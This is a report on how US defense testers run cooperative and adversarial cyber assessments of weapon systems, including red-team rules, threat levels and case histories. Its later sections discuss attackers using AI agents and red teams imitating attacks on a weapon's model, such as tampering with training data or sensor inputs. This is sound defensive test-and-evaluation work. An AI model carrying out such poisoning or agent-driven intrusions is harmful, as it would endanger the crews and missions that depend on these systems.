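The May 2018 guidance advised test agencies to hold the cooperative assessment "far enough in advance" of the adversarial one to allow for repairs, but "close enough" for the findings to remain relevant. The 2014 procedures encouraged agencies to share results so that programs could correct deficiencies, but did not describe this timing tradeoff.

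Suppose testers find 20 serious flaws in the radar. The crew corrects five within a week by changing settings. Another 12 need a software release that will take four months, and the last three need new hardware that is two years away. If the red team attacks after six weeks, 15 flaws remain, and the program manager can fairly object that most of them will soon be fixed. If it attacks after five months, only three of the original flaws remain, but the new release may have introduced others and closed routes that the attack plan depended on, so the testers would probably need to scan the radar again.

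The 2018 guidance set no limit in days on how long test results stay useful. In a 2010 memorandum, the Director's office had allowed test agencies to reuse a penetration test from the previous year, even one by another organization, if they had enough information to understand the threat it imitated and verify that it was adequate. That rule lapsed with the older procedures. A fixed period would be a poor guide because a ship's engine controls might stay the same for years while a planning application changes every week.

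Programs can also save time by combining the phase with other tests. The 2014 procedures allowed programs to combine it with developmental testing if the environment was realistic and the Director approved in advance. The 2018 guidance allowed a single event or a series, if the events together produced the complete set of data. Spreading the work over several events lets the program start repairs earlier, but the first findings are older by the time the red team arrives.

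OPTEVFOR prefers to hold both assessments on the same ship, aircraft or other test asset. When it has held the first in a laboratory, the second has usually taken longer because the team had to confirm that the laboratory findings also applied to the real equipment.

Under the 2020 guidebook, the program should have a plan with milestones for correcting all major vulnerabilities, and should document how the ones it cannot correct affect operations. It does not have to finish the repairs before the red team attacks, so the red team may exploit a known flaw. This is still useful if nobody knows whether the crew can cope with such an attack.

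### What a list of vulnerabilities leaves open

The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of how well a unit would survive an attack, because some flaws hardly affect the mission and the count depends on the testers' skill, tools and time.

A successful penetration test shows little about how an attack would affect the mission. With full access and no resistance from defenders, the team may prove that it can take control of the display server, but it has not measured how long real defenders would take to notice, whether they could remove an intruder, or whether the crew would miss a drone in the meantime. The 2014 procedures left collecting detection, response and recovery times to the adversarial assessment.

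Official guidance differs on what the cooperative assessment, the first phase, can evaluate. The 2020 guidebook told test agencies to plan to use it to examine a system's ability to prevent, mitigate and recover from attacks. The Navy uses the results only to evaluate prevention. The Navy's narrower use is easier to justify. Testers can inspect a backup or ask about a recovery plan in this phase, but a test in which no one defends the system is weak evidence of how well either would work under attack.

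The cooperative findings can reveal dangers that the later adversarial assessment does not. OPTEVFOR notes that its red team may carry out only some of the possible attack chains and will not run destructive tests, so the effects it observes may be milder than those described in the written deficiencies. Evaluators who relied on the adversarial results alone could underestimate the risk.

Some systems may reach the troops with evidence from only a cooperative assessment. When the Navy needs to field equipment urgently, its handbook suggests a tailored cooperative assessment to report deficiencies in preventing attacks. The commander who receives the equipment would then know some of the ways an enemy could get in, but not how the crew would cope once that happened.

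## How the adversarial assessment attacks a system during its mission

In the adversarial assessment, a red team tries to make the crew's mission fail, and the network defenders can fight back. Testers record how the crew and the defenders cope. For the truck-mounted radar, evaluators want to know whether the crew can still find incoming drones after an intruder gets into the system.

### From an approved plan to a working unit

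The test agency plans the attacks around particular missions. For a Navy system, planners decide early where the attackers will start and what they will try to achieve, such as degrading a function, blocking it or stealing data. OPTEVFOR also bases its questions about cyber survivability on its questions about effectiveness. For example, evaluators who ask whether the radar's crew can warn a missile battery in time also ask whether it can do so under cyberattack.

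In fiscal year 2025, the Director's office judged the draft plan for Space C2's adversarial assessment inadequate. Space C2 is a Space Force system for tracking objects in orbit and directing space operations. The office received no revised plan to approve, so it could not reach a conclusion about the system's cyber survivability. Space Operations Command still accepted the system's tracking and launch analysis software for operational use in September 2025.

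The equipment tested has to match what the troops will receive. In a November 2023 report on the F-15EX fighter, the Director's office called for cyber testing on a production-representative aircraft from the second production lot. The Air Force later moved the tests to the third lot. According to the Director's 2025 entry on the F-15EX, the Air Force completed the cooperative assessment that fiscal year and planned the adversarial one for the last quarter of 2025.

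Besides the defenders and the help desk, a realistic test under the May 2018 guidance may include system administrators, the unit's usual tactics and other systems that exchange information with the one being tested. For the radar, this could mean a working link to the missile battery and an administrator who also looks after other equipment.

A test also needs normal network traffic, because without it the defenders would probably look better than they are. One unfamiliar connection is easy to notice on a quiet test network, but on a working network defenders might have to find it among thousands of ordinary connections while also dealing with broken printers and forgotten passwords.

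OPTEVFOR accepts laboratory tests only when planners have no realistic alternative left, and it cautions that the results may not support any conclusion about survivability. In August 2025, for example, the T-7A training aircraft went through its sixth adversarial cyber test in a Boeing laboratory. These were developmental tests, and the Director's office still recommended that later testing assess cyber risks on the aircraft itself and its data link.

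### Insiders, nearsiders and outsiders

The red team can start from three positions. An insider, such as a radar operator with an account, already has legitimate access. A nearsider has no account but can get close to the equipment, perhaps as a cleaner or delivery driver on the base. An outsider has neither an account nor physical proximity and must get in through an outside network, a radio link or a supplier.

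Planners have to choose the attacker's starting position separately from its skill and resources. An unskilled insider, for example, may do more damage than an expert outsider who never gets past the firewall.

A successful attack from one position may be weak evidence of what an attacker could do from another. If a red team playing an insider alters the radar picture in ten minutes, evaluators learn that a disloyal operator could do the same, but not whether a foreign intelligence service could do it from abroad. The test is still relevant to outside attacks, because an outsider who steals an operator's password gains much of the same access.

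The Navy's own red team can currently work only on site, because it has not yet built and accredited the infrastructure for remote attacks. For a remote attack, OPTEVFOR brings in another red team that the National Security Agency has certified and the Navy has authorized. If the on-site team plays an outsider instead, part of the route from outside is simulated.

When OPTEVFOR grades how severe a weakness is, it also considers how many layers of physical security a real enemy would have to pass to achieve the same effect and whether any factory-set passwords the team used are publicly available.

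### Carrying out the attack

The Navy's red team follows its attacker storyboards through four stages: reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and post-exploitation. Post-exploitation covers what an intruder does after gaining control, such as extracting useful information, keeping access for later and moving into other networks. In the radar test, the team could follow the route the cooperative assessment found, from the maintenance laptop to the display server.

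The team then has to use its access to affect the mission, and the result depends partly on timing. Freezing the radar display as a group of drones approaches could make the missile battery miss its chance to fire, while doing so at midnight, when nothing is flying, may cause little more than a repair call. A red team might therefore hold its access for a day and do nothing visible until the mission reaches a critical point.

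The Navy's red team also does research each day of the test, typically after hours, to support the next day's attacks. This gives it some ability to respond to what it finds, although a real enemy could spend weeks doing the same.

### What the testers record

Appendix D of the 2025 guidebook on operational cyber testing lists the data for this phase, which cover attack vectors, protection, detection, response and mission effects. For the radar, the attack vector data would include the route from the laptop to the display server and the attacker's starting position and techniques. The protection data would show which attempts the defenses stopped and how difficult the successful ones were. For detection and response, testers would need to know who noticed the attack, when, and what they did about it. The mission data might show how many drones the crew reported too late.

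A timeline helps testers connect these records. The following one is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The red team logs in to the maintenance laptop. |
| 09:10 | It starts adding false aircraft to the radar picture. The crew can still track real drones, but more slowly. |
| 09:25 | An operator reports the strange aircraft to the network defenders. |
| 09:40 | The defenders disconnect the display server. The red team loses access and the picture goes blank. |
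| 11:00 | Technicians finish restoring the server from a clean copy, and the picture returns. |

Detection took 85 minutes if testers count from the break-in, or 15 minutes if they count from the first false aircraft. The intruder could explore the system for the full 85 minutes, and the crew worked with a false picture for the last 15 before anyone raised the alarm. Testers should also record that an operator noticed the attack and the network monitoring did not, because an attack with less visible effects might have continued unnoticed.

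Undetected attacks can distort the average detection time. For example, a red team might break in five times, and the defenders might detect three of the intrusions, after one, two and three hours, but miss the other two, which continue for 40 hours until the test ends. The average for the detected intrusions is two hours, but it rises to at least 17.2 hours if evaluators include the other two at their minimum of 40 hours. Evaluators could report the result more clearly by stating that the defenders missed two of the five intrusions and giving the detection times for the other three.

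### Removing the attacker and restoring the function

In the timeline, the defenders removed the attacker at 09:40, but the crew did not get its radar picture back until 11:00. A report that the defenders "contained" the attack in 30 minutes would be accurate, but it would omit the 80 minutes when the crew still had no radar picture.

The function can also return before the defenders remove the intruder. If the crew had switched to a clean backup display at 09:30, it could have resumed work ten minutes before the removal. If the defenders never found the intruder, the crew would be working again but still exposed to another attack. Testers therefore need to record separate times for removing the intruder and restoring the function, and to check that each really happened. Restoring from a backup copy that the intruder altered a week earlier, for example, could bring back the intruder along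 with the radar picture.

Defenders can harm the mission themselves when they respond to an attack. The false aircraft slowed the radar crew for half an hour, but disconnecting the server blinded the crew for more than twice as long. With the server disconnected, the crew would have missed drones arriving at 10:15. Locking every user account or blocking a data link that other units share could do similar harm.

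Disconnecting the server might still have been the right decision. The intruder might have been about to delete real drones from the picture, which could be worse than a blank screen because the crew would keep trusting what it saw. Evaluators have to compare the response with the other options available at the time, such as moving the crew to the backup display first.

A good decision also requires information that may be split between different people. The network defenders know about the intruder but may not know that drones are on their way, and the radar crew, which knows about the drones, may not know that someone is about to disconnect its server. Testing the crew and the defenders together can show whether they talk to each other in time.

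Evaluators should count harm from a defensive response as part of the attack's effect on the mission, because that harm would not have happened without the attack. An enemy who knows how the defenders usually react could deliberately set off an alarm to get them to shut down the radar.

### From the data to a verdict

OPTEVFOR judges four qualities, which it took from the Joint Staff's guide to cyber survivability:

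- *Prevent* covers how well the design protects the weapon's functions against attack.
- *Mitigate* is the ability to detect and respond to attacks that get through, so that operations can continue.
- *Recover* means returning to a known good condition, or at least restoring enough capability to complete the mission.
- *Adapt* is the ability to keep up with new threats and vulnerabilities over time, for example through continual software updates.

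The protection data relate most directly to prevention, and the detection and response data relate most directly to mitigation. The time at which the radar picture came back is evidence about recovery. Under the minimum standard, a crew that recovers only its most important display might still pass if that display is sufficient for the mission and returns soon enough.

Adaptation is harder to test, and OPTEVFOR does not expect it to affect how the red team carries out a test. A test can show that the radar's current software resists today's attacks, but not that the program office will repair a flaw discovered next year. Evidence of adaptation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the program's record of delivering updates.

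After the test, OPTEVFOR's cyber division checks the draft findings for technical accuracy. A working group then goes through the evidence for each mission, sometimes over several meetings. Finally, two senior boards review the conclusions. The second board includes OPTEVFOR's director, who has to agree with the conclusions.

A finding of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward if nothing relevant has changed since the test. OPTEVFOR can check that a program has corrected specific deficiencies, but this check alone cannot change the finding to "Cyber Survivable". A program normally needs a formal follow-on test to resolve a mission question it failed.

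This seems reasonable, because closing one attack path shows little about the others. The radar's program office could replace the laptop's factory password and still leave the display server open to an attack through the missile battery's network. The original deficiency may also have prevented testers from evaluating the rest of the mission. But a program can repair every flaw on the list and still keep the old verdict until it can arrange another test.

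### Survivability results in fiscal year 2025

In fiscal year 2025, the Director's office found six systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Over the previous nine years, it found 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) survivable.

The increase from 30 to 50 percent could be due to chance. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of being survivable, six or more of the 12 would be survivable about one time in eight. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 21 to 79 percent. If two of the six systems rated survivable had been rated not survivable, the rate would have been 33 percent, close to the earlier average.

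The mix of programs also varies from year to year, because the Director's office reports on those that reach a decision or finish a test that year. One year's reports may cover more software programs, while the next year's may cover more helicopters. The threats and the tests change too. A system that passed several years ago might fail against a current red team, and a less thorough test could miss a system's weaknesses.

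Survivability covers threats besides cyberattack, so the figures are also not a pass rate for adversarial assessments. A system could withstand the red team and still fail because of another threat. Cyberattack was the most common non-kinetic threat in the tests, and the office named it as the main source of the problems, but it did not publish a separate cyber verdict for each of the 12 systems in its summary.

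The Director's office reserves many detailed findings for classified reports. The Air Force's MH-139A helicopter, which protects nuclear convoys and missile fields, went through two cooperative and two adversarial phases during operational testing between January and June 2025. The office considered the testing adequate to judge survivability in those missions. It published some results on the helicopter's range, availability and faulty intercom, but held its full assessment of cyber survivability for a classified report.

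The new ground control system for GPS satellites will undergo similar testing. Its cooperative assessment began in September 2025, with an adversarial assessment to follow. The office also plans to compare the results with a March 2025 assessment of the control system now in use. The comparison could show whether the new system is harder to attack than the one it replaces, even if it has serious weaknesses. The public will probably not see the comparison, since the results are also going into a classified report.

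### The KC-46A tanker

The Air Force's KC-46A tanker shows how long cyber testing can take and how little of it may become public. The aircraft, a modified Boeing 767, refuels other aircraft in flight, carries cargo, evacuates patients and supports nuclear operations. The Air Force began its initial operational test in May 2019.

The early cyber tests went badly, and the public accounts of them are hard to reconcile. According to the Director's annual report for fiscal year 2020, the Air Force completed a cooperative assessment in October 2020 and carried out an adversarial one that December. In the following year's report, the Director's office wrote that the cooperative testers had been unable to follow their plan, and that part of an adversarial assessment in July 2021 had run into similar problems. It called the next adversarial assessment the second phase. The office put the details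 of the plan in a separate edition marked Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for information that the government restricts but does not classify.

The Air Force then returned to cooperative testing. The Director's office reported in its 2023 entry on the tanker that a third and final cooperative phase had begun that September and that the second adversarial phase was due in fiscal year 2024.

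*KC-46A IOT&E reaches new milestone*, from the Air Force's test center (AFOTEC), describes this last round. Eighteen testers from four organizations worked through 32 test cards, which are written instructions for individual test activities. They examined the tanker's radio equipment, cockpit electronics and onboard Ethernet network at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. In September the teams built a realistic refueling scenario to refine their objectives, and in December they used it in the test.

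The round took a year to coordinate. The base provided an aircraft with its crew and maintainers. AFOTEC's lead cyber planner said that an event like this would normally take four to five months of testing over several visits. Finding time on the ground for an aircraft in daily demand may be as difficult as finding a red team.

The adversarial phase was delayed beyond fiscal year 2024. In *KC-46A Pegasus*, its entry on the tanker for that year, the Director's office expected two adversarial assessments in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025. The Air Force completed both in December 2024 and issued a cyber report, completing the cyber testing in the approved plan. The program had a year after the last cooperative test to repair flaws, but the public entries do not show which flaws it repaired or whether anyone scanned the aircraft again before the red team attacked.

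The results are still not public. In its fiscal year 2025 entry, the Director's office confirmed that the assessments took place but gave no cyber findings and did not say whether they were classified. Its comments on survivability concerned only software that warns the crew about radar threats. The entry does not show whether the red team got into the aircraft or whether a crew under attack managed to refuel another aircraft.

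In May 2020, the office told the Air Force that it would not submit its own report until testers had evaluated a production-representative version of the Remote Vision System, the cameras and displays that operators use to guide the refueling boom. The Air Force is still working with Boeing to upgrade that system and redesign the boom. Meanwhile, Air Mobility Command has approved the tanker for deployment with limitations.

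The upgrade could also make the December 2024 results less relevant. The red team tested the aircraft before the Air Force had finished the new cameras, displays and software, which might close some attack paths and open others. The Navy treats a change that may introduce new attack paths as a reason to consider testing again. The public entry on the KC-46A includes no plan for another cyber test after the upgrade.

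## How capable an attacker the testers must imitate

If a red team fails to disrupt a mission, the weapon may be well protected or the team may have been too weak. Evaluators can't tell which unless they know what enemy the red team was imitating and how closely. The capability, access and methods that the team imitates are called the threat portrayal.

### From intelligence to an attack plan

Planners first need to know who is likely to attack the system, and how. The 2014 procedures from the Director's office required the test plan to identify the specific threat the red team would portray. The office also checked whether the intelligence community had validated that threat, meaning analysts had confirmed the description against what they know about real enemies. The May 2018 guidance directed planners to the Defense Intelligence Agency's general assessment of foreign computer network operations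 and to any threat documents validated for the particular system.

Planners then compare the enemy's methods with what the red team can do. Suppose analysts believe a foreign intelligence service can send false commands over the truck-mounted radar's internal wiring. A red team with tools only for ordinary computer networks could not fully portray that enemy. Under the 2018 guidance, programs had to list any attack tools that the cyber teams lacked and would need to develop. A program may have time to pay for a missing tool if it discovers the shortage two years before the test, but with only two months left it will probably have to report a test limitation.

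The portrayal also depends on the access and time the red team gets. Testers can make up for some missing access by giving the team a password that a real enemy would have stolen, but missing time is harder to replace. Suppose a team has a 2 percent chance each working day of finding a hidden route into the radar. Its chance of finding the route is 18 percent over a two-week test with ten working days, and more than 99 percent over 250 working days, or about a year. Real searches are less regular, but a short test can easily miss something that a patient enemy would find.

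Testers also have some advantages over real attackers. Lawfare, a national security law website, noted in its *Summary* of a 2018 GAO report that testers had classified specifications for the systems they attacked. They also had less time and fewer resources than an advanced attacker would. These differences do not necessarily cancel out. The radar's design documents might save a team months of reconnaissance but would not give it a tool that takes a year to build.

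### The office that supplies threat intelligence

Since 2000, the Director's office and the Defense Intelligence Agency have jointly run an office that connects intelligence analysts with weapons testers. According to *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the Director's chapter on it for fiscal year 2025, the office's analysts, engineers, modelers and scientists assess enemy weapons, help testers obtain foreign equipment, and lead checks on whether simulated threats resemble the real ones closely enough.

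TETRA gave the Director's staff more than 75 briefings on cyber threats that year. It also supplied intelligence for tests of the Patriot air-defense system's command network, so testers could use current enemy methods. It described how enemies might attack the command and communications systems of the missile in Conventional Prompt Strike, a program to develop long-range hypersonic missiles. Its assessments for the defense of Guam covered military systems and the island's critical civilian infrastructure.

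TETRA also reviews the validated threat reports that programs use to plan tests. The Director's office reported that, for one unnamed program, TETRA checked that the report covered evolving cyber threats and vulnerabilities from new technologies, including machine learning and cloud computing. Such a review can lead planners to include an attack on a model in a test, but the red team still needs the skill and tools to carry it out.

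Most of the threat models that TETRA finished that year imitated physical or electronic threats. They included 10 radio-frequency models, 10 infrared or electro-optical models and more than 50 electronic warfare models. Testers can compare a simulated enemy radar with measurements of the real one. A red team's realism is harder to check this way because people decide what to do next as the attack unfolds.

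In its fiscal year 2022 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the Director's office reported that information about advanced enemies was often too highly classified for assessment teams to imitate them fully.

### The scale from nascent to advanced

GAO published the Defense Department's threat levels in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The scale has four levels:

| Level | What the attacker can do |
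|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organized cyber capability and knows only what is publicly available about the target network. |
| Limited | Uses public tools to spy on or attack unencrypted networks that are easy to reach and run common operating systems. Does some strategic planning. |
| Moderate | Uses customized malware to collect intelligence widely and get into more isolated networks. Sometimes causes limited effects on infrastructure that is critical to defense. |
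| Advanced | May run long, complex operations that combine several intelligence sources to get into high-value networks. May study a target in detail to do more damage. |

These definitions leave a red team with a lot to interpret. *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (Wells and Hoover, 2016) describes a similar but more concrete scale for the Department of Homeland Security. Its limited attacker knows as much about the target network as an ordinary user, and its moderate attacker knows as much as an administrator. The advanced attacker understands the target's operations as well as an experienced operator does and knows as much about the network as a domain administrator, who controls a whole group of computers. The moderate attacker's hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the advanced attacker's is custom-made and costs millions. These are not Pentagon definitions,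 but they show roughly how much more an advanced portrayal requires.

The Joint Staff's cyber survivability scheme has a fifth level, "extreme", above advanced, according to *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2025) from SERC, a university research center that works for the Pentagon.

### Why every system gets the advanced threat

The Joint Staff's scheme allows the expected threat to vary by system, but the Director's office applies a single standard to operational tests. Its May 2018 guidance called an advanced cyber threat "appropriate for all systems", and the 2025 guidebook on operational cyber testing takes the same position. A program could therefore design a spare-parts database to withstand a limited attacker and then have to test it against an advanced one.

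One reason for a uniform standard is that an enemy can use an unimportant system to reach an important one. A foreign intelligence service might have no interest in the radar's spare parts but still break into the parts database because the maintenance laptop is configured to trust it. An advanced attacker can also use simple methods when they are good enough, so a well-planned test that portrays an advanced attacker should include the attacks weaker enemies would try.

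The main disadvantage of imitating a major power is that few teams can do it, so using one to test a parts database may leave it unavailable for a missile system. A commander also needs to know how skilled an attacker would have to be to exploit a flaw. Almost any enemy could exploit a radar's unchanged factory password, but if the radar fails only against a custom tool for its internal wiring, the risk comes mainly from well-funded states.

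Evaluators can deal with the second problem by recording the difficulty of each attack. In 2014, the Director's office wanted the adversarial assessment to show how a system's vulnerability varied with the attacker's experience. A single verdict on how the system fared against an advanced threat would omit that information unless the report also explained which attacks succeeded and what they required.

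### The gap between red teams and real enemies

For years, red teams have struggled to meet the standard. In *Cybersecurity*, its chapter for fiscal year 2018, the Director's office described a gap between the department's red teams and the most capable attackers. One Army team took part in more than 200 events that year. It usually met its goals for portraying the threat but increasingly needed more time. Other assessments had no red team because none was available. Some of the best people had left for commercial jobs with higher pay or less travel, and the teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools.

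A year later, in *FY19 Cybersecurity*, the office described "a widening gap" between red teams and nation-state threats. Of the eight teams it listed as certified by the National Security Agency, several imitated enemy malware and methods well, but most operated at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely reach the advanced level. Some certified teams had lost so much expertise that the office could no longer use them effectively. Certification alone was therefore weak evidence that a team could imitate the attacker a test required.

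The shortage directly affected weapons tests. The office monitored more than 60 operational cyber tests across 36 programs in fiscal year 2019, and most imitated a threat significantly weaker than an advanced enemy. The year before, the office had called an advanced threat appropriate for every system.

In fiscal year 2022, the Director's office still saw "a large gap", which it blamed on limited tools, weak tactics, too little time on the network, unrealistic exercise rules and a failure to plan attacks as complete campaigns. Meanwhile, private companies were hiring away the department's cyber operators with high salaries and remote work.

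The office had some ways to narrow the gap. It sponsored a working group to find or develop better tools, and it could call on specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry. These specialists supported cybersecurity testing of the F-35 and F-22 fighters and of a new land-based nuclear missile. A few specialists can improve a high-priority test, but they can't cover every system under oversight, and demand for them was still growing.

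Later statements are more general. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that the Pentagon's weapons testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for emerging technologies, including cyber and AI. The Director's latest annual report, for fiscal year 2025, called for the test workforce, policies and infrastructure to keep pace with cyber and AI. Neither shows what level of threat red teams can now imitate. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 required a review of the red teams, but the findings do not appear to be public.

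The enemy may also have improved. At a U.S. Senate hearing on Cyber Command during the Congress that began in January 2025, a senator said that additional advanced Chinese hacking groups had been detected over the previous year. This could partly reflect better detection, so it is only weak evidence of how fast the threat is growing.

The gap makes favorable test results harder to trust than unfavorable ones. If a moderately capable red team stops the radar from working, an advanced enemy with similar access could probably do so too, but an advanced enemy might still succeed where the team fails. Some systems that the Director's office has judged survivable might therefore have failed against a stronger attacker. In fiscal year 2018, red teams had more trouble getting into networks, which the office attributed partly to better defenses and partly to the teams' lack of time to prepare attacks.

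Tests that imitate less capable attackers are still useful. In 2018, the office found that low-capability techniques too often put missions at risk. A program can find basic flaws, such as unchanged factory passwords, without an elite red team, and leaving them unfixed would waste that team's time.

### Attackers who use AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as scanning a network, reading the results and trying an attack. In its 2018 chapter, the Director's office said it expected automation and AI to change cyber operations profoundly, and it recommended supporting the red teams with tools that could automate attacks. In 2019, it reported that it had begun developing semi-automated tools to combine human creativity with machine speed.

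In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress also created a demonstration program for automated security validation tools. The Director's office listed the program as complete in its *2024 Executive Summary*. These tools do not necessarily imitate an enemy's agents. For example, a tool that reruns a fixed set of known attacks can save a red team time, but it does not adapt to the defenders.

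The AI work that TETRA described for fiscal year 2025 mostly concerned other problems. TETRA studied 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and continued developing models of enemy systems that use AI. It was also building software to summarize intelligence documents and find contradictions between them. The software could help planners choose a more realistic threat, but it is not evidence that red teams attack weapons with AI agents. Some may do so in classified tests, but the public accounts do not establish that this is a normal part of an adversarial assessment.

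AI agents could make the existing threat levels misleading, because those levels assume that capability depends heavily on an attacker's own skill and resources. A group with little training might use an agent to carry out an attack that once required experts. Evaluators who had graded the attack as very difficult would then need to grade it again, even if the radar had not changed.

Agents could also let an attacker do more in a short time. Suppose 20 agents search for the hidden route from the earlier example, each with a 2 percent chance of finding it per day. If their searches were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed within ten days would be about 98 percent, compared with 18 percent for the single team. Copies of the same model would probably miss some of the same flaws, so the real advantage could be much smaller. Twenty agents might also set off more alarms. A red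 team would need to try this against working defenders to find out whether the extra attempts overwhelmed them or exposed the attack.

### Imitating an attack on a model

An advanced enemy might also attack the model inside a weapon, for example by tampering with its training data or with what its sensors receive. In 2022, the Director's office was still working out what a red team would need for this. It started a working group with research centers, national laboratories, universities and red teams to identify suitable assessment methods, measures, attack tools and test ranges.

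To imitate an attacker convincingly, a test team would probably need people who understand machine learning as well as people who know the weapon and its mission. If the radar used a model to distinguish drones from birds, an expert in ordinary network attacks might take over the display without knowing how to make the model misclassify a drone. A machine-learning expert might fool the model in a laboratory, but with a signal that no real drone could produce.

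The red team would also need the information a real attacker might have. A foreign intelligence service might steal a copy of the model, so testers could reasonably give one to the red team, much as they provide credentials in other tests. They would need to record this help, because an attack that works with a copy might be much harder for an enemy who could only watch the radar from a distance.

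Attacks on training data are especially hard to imitate in a short test. An enemy might tamper with the data a year before the mission, but a red team that arrives for a two-week test would find the model already trained. To imitate this attack, the team would need to start much earlier, or the program would have to train a separate model on altered data in a safe environment.

Some attacks need physical equipment instead. For the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, TETRA worked with the department's Center for Countermeasures on a way to imitate enemy lasers that degrade the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light, and the center identified a capability for upcoming tests. Such a test could show whether the vehicle handles poor sensor data, but it would show little about whether an enemy could craft a signal to cause one specific mistake.

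The Army has also planned a dedicated effort, called Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence, to test new military AI and machine-learning technologies against realistic threats. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of an Army budget line from a company that tracks federal spending, describes the effort as part of a program to strengthen red teams. The program also covers long-running attacks on military networks and the development of enemy tactics.

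The Army requested $10.1 million for the whole budget line in fiscal year 2025, up from the $6.0 million Congress enacted for 2024. The line also pays for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities in Army weapons, and the summary gives no separate figure for the counter-AI effort. HigherGov attributes the increase particularly to new red team functions. The Army forecast $6.4 million for 2026 and $6.6 million by 2029, so it apparently did not plan to sustain the increase. The public record does not show whether the Army has finished the capability or used it in an operational test.

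## Rules and practical limits on what the test team may attack

A red team needs permission to attack, even if it can imitate an advanced enemy. Network defenders could not tell an unauthorized test from a real break-in, and a mistake by the team could ground aircraft or expose classified data. The rules that prevent such harm also limit what evaluators can conclude from a test.

### Who authorizes a red team

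Three authorities share the decision to let a team attack a system under the Defense Department instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams*, which took effect on January 11, 2024. The National Security Agency certifies that the team can imitate an enemy with minimal risk to military networks. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, accredits the team to work across network boundaries. The system's authorizing official then gives the team access for a specific event. Authorizing officials also decide whether systems may operate.

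An accredited team would therefore still need the authorizing official's agreement to attack the truck-mounted radar. If the attack led into the missile battery's network, the team might need a second official's agreement, while a real intruder could follow the connection without permission. The Director's office approves the test plan and oversees the red team's work on programs under oversight, but under the instruction, the authorizing officials decide on access.

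Red teams can work openly with the owners of a system that is still in acquisition testing, but when a team assesses a live operational network, only a few trusted agents know about the team's activities.

### What the rules of engagement contain

Rules of engagement are the limits agreed for one mission. Cyber Command's standing ground rules set more general requirements for red teams. The department's instruction cites these ground rules but does not reproduce them.

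The rules have to specify the targets. The Navy's test organization, OPTEVFOR, also keeps two lists of exceptions. Until the test ends, the team may not scan, touch or access an *off-limits* component, or do anything else that could directly alter it. A *no effect/no strike* component is not a target, but the team may still pass through it or keep a foothold there. For example, the team could go through the radar's router to reach the display server if the router were on the no-strike list, but not if it were off limits.

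Some actions may be forbidden even on a permitted target. The team might be allowed to add false aircraft to the radar picture but not to erase the server's disk. Some weapons also contain anti-tamper devices, which protect sensitive technology from people who try to examine or alter it. OPTEVFOR expects its red team to know how to avoid triggering these devices.

Trusted agents coordinate the test without warning the people under attack. They sign nondisclosure agreements and may not reveal when an operation starts or ends, which machines the team is targeting or what methods it uses. If one of them told the defenders when to expect an attack, the detection times would be nearly worthless. The department also requires red teams to report their activities to the headquarters that defends its networks, so that defenders do not mistake a test for a real attack or dismiss a foreign intruder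 as the red team.

The instruction does not set out a halt procedure, so the ground rules or the mission rules have to supply the details. A workable procedure would name the people who can stop the test and explain how they can reach the team at any hour. It would also need to cover software that is already running. If real drones approached the base during the radar test, the crew would need the false aircraft removed from its screen immediately, and ordering the red team to stop work would not remove them.

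After the test, the red team reports the vulnerabilities, its methods and any mission effects. The organization it attacked must then reset the network and report that it has done so. As part of the reset, the organization destroys notes that list the red team's addresses and signatures, and unblocks those addresses. Otherwise, defenders could recognize the same team next time without having become any better at catching an enemy. For Navy tests, the program office plans and pays for restoring the equipment, and the test strategy must allow time for it.

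### Getting in and doing harm

Limits often leave evaluators with evidence for only half of an attack. They can show either that an attacker could get past the system's defenses or how the equipment and crew would respond if an attacker were already in, but not both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radar's crew fails in 10 percent of its missions normally and in 60 percent when its display freezes. If *p* is the probability that an attacker gets in and freezes the display during a mission, the overall failure rate is:

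*p* × 0.60 + (1 − *p*) × 0.10

If *p* is 5 percent, the crew fails in 12.5 percent of missions, and if *p* is 80 percent, it fails in half. Officials can establish the 60 percent figure by freezing the display themselves, but that test doesn't measure *p*. If a red team breaks into the server and then has to stop, the test provides evidence about access but not about how the crew would perform. A report needs to state which of these things the testers demonstrated and which they assumed.

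### What each limit does to the result

Safety rules mostly limit evidence about the harm a cyberattack could cause. No responsible official would let a red team interfere with the flight controls of an aircraft in the air or the firing circuit of a loaded launcher. Testers can attack the aircraft on the ground or a launcher with no live missile. The ground test may show that a false command reaches the flight computer, but not whether a pilot at low altitude would notice in time to recover.

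If the rules put the missile battery's network off limits, the test team's report will contain no successful attack from there, however weak that network is. For each route without a successful attack, evaluators should therefore record whether the defenses blocked it, the team did not get to it, or the rules forbade it. OPTEVFOR requires a formal test limitation when testers cannot collect the data they need to judge survivability. The program office must also propose another way to evaluate any component it puts off limits.

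Short test windows favor attacks that work quickly, and setup and restoration can shorten the windows further. In the earlier example, a team had a 2 percent chance of finding a hidden route each day, which gave it an 18 percent chance of success over ten working days. If the team needs two days to set up and the crew needs two days to restore the radar, six days remain and the chance falls to 11 percent. The Navy's red team may not be able to stay longer because it serves many programs. When it cannot cover a test and no outside team is available, senior staff decide which programs have priority.

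Contractors may own equipment that a weapon depends on. The Director's office wrote in *F-22A*, its fiscal year 2025 entry on the Air Force fighter, that maintainers still rely on Lockheed Martin's staff to diagnose hardware failures. An enemy might try to reach an aircraft through a contractor's diagnostic equipment or network. Defense Department officials can authorize attacks on the department's own systems, but they would need the contractor's consent to attack its property. Without it, testers can learn what a compromised diagnostic computer would do to the aircraft, but not how hard the computer would be to compromise.

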